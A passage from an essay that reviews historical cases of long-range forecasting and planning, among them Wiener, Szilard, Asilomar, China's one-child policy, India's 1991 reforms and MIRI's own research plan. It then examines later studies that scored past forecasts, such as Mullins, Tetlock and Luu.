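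Wiener did update his views. At the end of his chapter on automation in the 1954 edition, he reported that he had met business managers who took the social dangers seriously, and that he was less pessimistic than in 1950. But in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, dated August 1963, he wrote that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural". Unemployment that year was 5.7%, slightly lower than when he wrote to Reuther. He may have been thinking of the laid-off factory workers, but he seems to have taken a fairly ordinary job market as confirmation of his forecast. MIRI's sentence therefore has some support, though not from anything Sinick cited.

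Sinick also left out the part of Wiener's work closest to MIRI's own concerns. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for people to understand what had gone wrong in time to stop it. Sinick found this too vague to check and told Muehlhauser that he could find nothing later by Wiener on the subject, although Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* is partly about it.

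### What late-2026 employment figures can settle

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well below its level in 1949. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, but the rate fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

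An effect of AI on employment is likely to appear first among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to study jobs in which AI can do much of the work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for conditions at each firm, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

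Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Young people who can't get work in one occupation may take a job in another, as the economists' argument predicts. They may also end up in a worse job, which neither an employment count nor an unemployment rate would show.

These figures give no reason to think Wiener's dated forecast was right after all, but they don't refute his undated one. Employers still need people for much ordinary work, and until machines can do nearly all of it more cheaply, low unemployment is consistent with both Wiener's view and his critics'.

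In 1949, the choice of action mattered as much as the forecast. If the unions had suppressed automation, they would have given up decades of higher productivity to prevent a depression that wasn't coming. Arrhenius's mistake about whether warming would be good carried a similar danger. Wiener's other suggestion, that workers should own a share of the machines, could have benefited them whether or not his forecast was right.

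### Szilard's patent and the Asilomar conference

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, applied for a patent the next year and in 1936 assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Sinick concluded that this forecast was too obvious to be interesting. He argued that anything that releases a huge amount of energy can be a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis hardly needed foresight to want to keep it from them. He would have been more impressed if Szilard had acted years before the Nazis took power.

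The forecast was harder to make than this suggests. The danger was obvious to anyone who believed that a chain reaction could work, but few physicists did. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Nobody discovered fission, the reaction that makes a bomb possible, until the end of 1938.

Katja Grace examined the case much more thoroughly in a 2015 report for MIRI, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. She credited Szilard with several important correct predictions but found that the patent achieved little, since it neither kept the science secret nor got the military interested. His later efforts went better. After the discovery of fission, he persuaded some physicists to hold back sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. Grace judged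 that Szilard probably slowed the German bomb project somewhat, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

Szilard had his insight almost twelve years before the first atomic bomb, but the action that seems to have helped came about six years before it, when he knew which element and which experiments mattered. The early insight may still have been useful, because it let him see the danger as soon as he heard about fission.

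Grace also wrote a report on the Asilomar conference, which Sinick had barely examined. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions matched to the risk of each kind of experiment. The US government based its 1976 guidelines on their work and later relaxed them as experience suggested that most of the research was safe. The conference is a good example of scientists restraining themselves, but it is weak evidence about planning for an event decades away, because they were deciding about experiments they could have run within months.

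### China's one-child policy

China's leaders introduced the one-child policy around 1980 to change the size of the population decades later. It was one of the largest targeted interventions ever. Sinick looked up the fertility figures and found that the average number of children per woman fell from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and then to about 1.63. About three-quarters of the decline therefore came before the policy.

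The earlier decline doesn't show that the government had little effect, because during the 1970s it was already pressing couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. In *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai rejected the official claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births, and argued that economic development would have lowered fertility anyway. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), Daniel Goodkind compared China with other countries and estimated that all the restrictions since the early 1970s had made the population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. Such estimates depend heavily on which countries researchers use to represent a China without restrictions.

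Sinick was even less sure whether the policy had done good. Smaller families could invest more in each child, but officials committed serious human rights abuses to enforce the limit, and a preference for sons left many men unable to find wives. He guessed that the policy was bad on balance. Later events support his guess. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, its population began to shrink in 2022, and the government now encourages people to have more children.

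The case also has a link to *The Limits to Growth* that MIRI's findings don't mention. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced much of the policy's scientific justification to Song Jian, a missile scientist who learned about European population models like the Club of Rome's on a 1978 trip. This is at least part of an answer, though not an encouraging one, to Muehlhauser's question about what came of the book's ideas.

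### The think tank and India's recovery

Sinick dropped Cold War efforts aimed at winning decades later, such as investment in education, because he saw no way to connect any of them to the outcome. A claim about India in 1991 had the same problem but was too interesting to dismiss.

India nearly ran out of foreign currency in 1991. Its government responded by opening up the economy, and growth recovered quickly. The development economist Lant Pritchett told the charity evaluator GiveWell that most of the key people behind the reforms had been influenced by a think tank that the Ford Foundation had set up ten years earlier. Until the reforms, the think tank had seemed to have no effect. Pritchett put the value of India's recovery in the trillions of dollars.

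Sinick wrote to Pritchett asking for papers on the subject. Pritchett knew of none, because he had heard the story from people involved. He suggested a researcher who might know more, but she didn't reply to Sinick.

The think tank may not have been decisive, because two important reformers had plenty of other chances to meet the same ideas. Manmohan Singh, the finance minister who carried out the reforms, had criticized India's closed trade policy in his Oxford doctoral research in the early 1960s. Montek Singh Ahluwalia had spent years at the World Bank. The International Monetary Fund also wanted reforms in return for its loans.

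But the think tank needn't have been decisive to be worth the money. If the reforms were worth $1 trillion and the think tank made them 0.1 percentage points more likely, its expected value was $1 billion. In *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020), Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead use this kind of reasoning to argue that donors should fund research and advocacy on economic growth. However, no historian could detect an effect of 0.1 points, so a donor who relies on such an argument has to accept that historical evidence will probably never confirm it.

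If Pritchett's story is true, it favors broad interventions. The Ford Foundation helped a group of economists learn about policies that might be useful someday, and they were in a position to act when the crisis of 1991 came, even though the foundation hadn't foreseen it.

### What became of MIRI's own plan

MIRI's plan to research Friendly AI had prompted the study. For several years after 2013 its staff worked on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should behave. The best-known result is "logical induction" (2016), a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. In 2017 MIRI began putting much of its effort into newer lines of research, which it kept mostly private.

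In December 2020 MIRI announced that this newer research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it now thought technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, so it put public communication and policy first and argued for an international halt to the development of more advanced systems.

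Muehlhauser had said a targeted action could go wrong in three ways, and the one that best fits MIRI's theory is that it had no bearing on the event. The theory was meant for people who would design an AI's reasoning deliberately. Companies instead built the most capable systems by training very large neural networks, whose reasoning even their makers only partly understand. Theorems about ideal reasoners may yet prove useful, but they are hard to apply to such networks.

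MIRI also got the timing wrong. In 2013 it was preparing for events "at least a few decades away", but by late 2026 many forecasters expected AI as capable as the best human experts within a few years. Slow theoretical work made more sense when there seemed to be decades to finish it and pass it on. The shorter timeline also weakens the objection that MIRI set out to test, because people acting now can examine the systems they are dealing with.

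This is one small organization's experience, and its plan could have failed because the problem was very hard and few people were working on it, rather than because the event was far off. The main judges of the failure are also MIRI's own leaders, who considered whether the research could prevent a catastrophe, a much higher standard than whether it did some good. Judging only the theorems also leaves out a benefit Muehlhauser had expected, which was that the work would bring talented people into the field early on.

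## Later studies that scored past forecasts

Muehlhauser later took up much the same question at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he wrote that most of the arguments he had seen on the subject were anecdotal. People listed a few old forecasts that looked prescient or a few that had failed badly, depending on whether they thought long-range forecasting was possible. MIRI's list of cases had a similar weakness, which is why one reader in 2013 proposed scoring everything in a whole domain. The later studies don't go that far, but most take a book or a set of reports and score its forecasts in bulk.

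### The Year 2000

Herman Kahn, a military strategist known for his work on nuclear war, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The worst-rated was human hibernation for months or years.

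Under this strict rule, a forecast would fail if seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not Yet", because the average would be 2.125. The scale also mixes two questions, since judges had to consider both how remarkable a forecast was and whether it came true.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computing and communication, and no more than 50% in any other field. He wondered whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. That is plausible, because a forecaster in 1967 could extend a trend in electronics but had no such trend for hibernation. But the forecasts all came from one book, so Kahn and Wiener may simply have known more about computers or been lucky.

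Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argued that they were hugely overconfident. They had written that, for each innovation, some responsible opinion gave it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by then.

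He had doubts about this reading because many of the forecasts were so radical and specific that it was hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them to succeed. He thought Kahn and Wiener might have meant only that 90 to 95% of the items had a great likelihood, which could be anything from 65 to 90%. He settled on the first reading because the book had a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second list, each of the 100 innovations must have had a probability above 83%.

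The inference depends heavily on a loose phrase. Kahn and Wiener may have thought the second list less likely on the whole without checking that the two ranges never overlapped. But they look overconfident even on the milder reading. If they gave about 92 of the items a probability of 65 to 90%, they should have expected roughly 60 to 83 of those to come true.

Muehlhauser had other reservations. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their book is full of statements that read like predictions. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were too vague to judge. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there was no baseline against which to compare Kahn and Wiener's accuracy.

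In a separate review the same year, Muehlhauser traced well-known AI predictions back to their sources. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people now exaggerate how much there was. Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

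### Hundreds of forecasts at once

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a much larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Muehlhauser chose 17 documents, mostly ones whose forecasts seemed to have taken serious work, and Carie Mullins and a team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology checked their predictions. The documents included *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and *Our Common Future*, a 1987 United Nations report on development and the environment that was also on MIRI's 2013 list of cases to investigate. Mullins dropped the UN report because it cited other people's forecasts instead of making its own.

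The team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 documents and judged 761 clear enough to assess. They verified the outcomes of 435. They then removed 12 extreme cases, all failures, which left 423 for the statistical tests and made the forecasters look slightly better.

Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 has a span of ten years and a margin of three, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1967 about 2000 has a margin of almost ten years each way.

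By this rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. *The Year 2000* scored 12 out of 32, and *The Limits to Growth* scored 2 out of 3. Three forecasts are too few to judge a book by, and in 2018 nobody could yet score the collapse in its standard run. Economic forecasts did worst of any subject, at 18%, and population forecasts did best, at 41%. The results also varied with the forecasters' method:

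| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. But all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, the oldest document in the set and one of the vaguest. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to that study rather than to the forecasting method.

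Mullins also found that success hardly depended on how far ahead people were looking. The rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. However, the margin for error grows with the time span, so a distant forecast is easier to pass. The effect is visible in Mullins's own estimate of how well a random guess would do. It assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years (the longest forecast, 36 years, plus the largest error, 23). The window for a forecast *t* years ahead is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so the chance of a lucky hit is

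(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

Guesses would succeed 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a thirty-year one. The average over all spans from 1 to 36 years is 21%, and Mullins compared every group of forecasts with that average. Compared with guesses over the same span, the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well. For forecasts of more than 20 years, guesses would succeed between 23% and 38% of the time, so a success rate of 36% is not much better than guessing. By this comparison, accuracy does seem to fall as the span grows, though there were only 47 ten-year forecasts.

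Another of Mullins's conclusions, that every method beat guessing, doesn't follow from the tests, because they could only detect a method that was significantly worse than a guess. Expert opinion scored below the 21% average, but not by enough for the main test to rule out chance.

In his notes for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser objected that Mullins had treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990, which was close to the true figure of 58.5%. Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. That was five years early, outside the 3.6-year margin for a 12-year forecast.

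Other forecasts fit this scheme even worse. In 1975 NASA predicted which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins counted this as a 13-year error because the stations already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser also found forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Such forecasts can't come true early or late, yet some received a timing error of zero. Since the scheme scores some forecasts too harshly and others too leniently, the true success rate could be above or below 35%. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thought it might be useful to score the same forecasts in another way.

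### Why old forecasts teach so little

By 2019 Muehlhauser had concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, and he gave seven reasons.

Some forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to check. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but one of the two sources Mullins found counted people from the age of 15, and the two sources disagreed substantially.

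A forecaster's score can also be hard to interpret. If half of someone's forecasts come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 90%. Long-range forecasters have rarely stated probabilities. There is usually no baseline either, so a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy.

The remaining three reasons make the results hard to apply elsewhere. First, forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts. Second, few studies were designed to show what made some forecasters more accurate than others. Third, Open Philanthropy's own forecasts were unlike those in the studies, since its staff wrote them quickly and often imprecisely, although many of the staff had practiced estimating probabilities.

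These obstacles also apply to MIRI's study. Arrhenius gave no probability for his estimate of warming, and nobody in 1949 took a poll to compare with Norbert Wiener's fears. Muehlhauser did not conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible. Open Philanthropy planned to keep making long-range forecasts with stated probabilities so that it could eventually learn from its own record.

### Tetlock's experts after five years and after 25

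Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research avoided most of these problems. People often cite it as showing that experts' forecasts of events more than five years away are no better than chance. Tetlock had made the weaker claim that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and Muehlhauser found that the decline was smaller than he had expected.

One of Tetlock's measures is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A perfect score is 0, and experts scored .023 on short-term forecasts and .026 on long-term ones. Each score is an average of squared gaps between probability and frequency, so its square root gives the typical gap, which grew only from about 15 to 16 percentage points. The experts' ability to tell which events were more likely fell more noticeably, from .027 to .021 (higher is better). But "long-term" usually meant three to five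 years. When Tetlock wrote his book, he had very few results from ten-year forecasts and none from 25-year ones, so he couldn't measure how accuracy changes over decades.

Better evidence came when some of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgments that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether 40 borders or states would change through conflict, negotiation or secession. Tetlock and his colleagues credited Muehlhauser's "prodding" and wrote that the article might never have existed without him.

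The researchers used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores .01 if the event happens and .81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores .25. One baseline was to predict that nothing would ever change. The other, "base rate" in the table, was to assign every case a probability equal to how often such changes turned out to occur, which no one could have known in advance.

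| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | .02 | .02 | .03 | .02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | .10 | .09 | .06 | .03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | .12 | .10 | .08 | .05 |
| Borders, 5 years | .10 | .09 | .06 | .06 |
| Borders, 10 years | .13 | .11 | .07 | .07 |
| Borders, 25 years | .23 | .17 | .15 | .15 |

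Both groups became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, but even at 25 years they beat the baselines. Nuclear specialists did clearly better than other well-educated forecasters. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to countries that didn't. The non-specialists' averages were 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over non-specialists.

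The border specialists had only about a minute for each country, but the nuclear specialists had to work just as fast. Tetlock and colleagues therefore found it more plausible that the results differed because people understand the causes of nuclear proliferation better than the causes of border changes, not because of poor working conditions. The engineering needed to build a bomb is much better defined than the politics that leads to a new border. An expert on nuclear weapons may need to ask only a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in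 2006.

This explanation fits the results, but the study can't establish it. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on how they judged India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledged that this favored the optimists.

Another weakness appears in the forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists' average estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years was 5%, and the others' was 13%. The specialists scored better because none was used, but they would have scored worse if one had been. Two decades without nuclear war cannot show which group judged the danger more accurately, and the same is true of any rare catastrophe.

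### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Other writers have scored well-known futurists, with very different results. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) on his blog Cold Takes. He used an assessment by Arb Research of three science fiction writers who had made predictions 30 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including some that Karnofsky considered far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke did about as well, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein was right closer to 35% of the time. Karnofsky added that these predictions were made with much less care than present-day forecasts about AI.

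Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list to avoid choosing them for their records. He scored Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting ever faster technological progress, at 7% accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

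Luu blamed a habit of applying one or two big ideas to every subject without learning much about it, which is close to Tetlock's description of hedgehogs. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that the gain at the time was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The people he rated highly, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, mostly knew their subjects in depth. But Luu had picked them from memory because they had good records, so they are weak evidence that deep knowledge led to those records.

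Karnofsky and Luu assessed different people, so both could be right. The results also depend heavily on who does the scoring. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, while Luu scored the same list at 7%. They must have had very different standards for what counts as a correct prediction.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier LessWrong post, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. It concludes that futurists have been much better at judging what will become technically possible than when, and have shown little ability to predict the social consequences. A scorer who cares mainly about feasibility will therefore rate them more highly than one who also requires accurate dates. Someone planning an intervention usually needs to know the date and the consequences too, as Arrhenius's case showed.

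Some of this scoring may soon take less work. In the 2025 LessWrong post *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a user reported promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method and asked what would give readers confidence in a language model's evaluation. Automation could make it practical to score many more people, and to have several models score the same list to see how far they disagree, but it can't supply the probabilities and baselines that the original forecasters left out.
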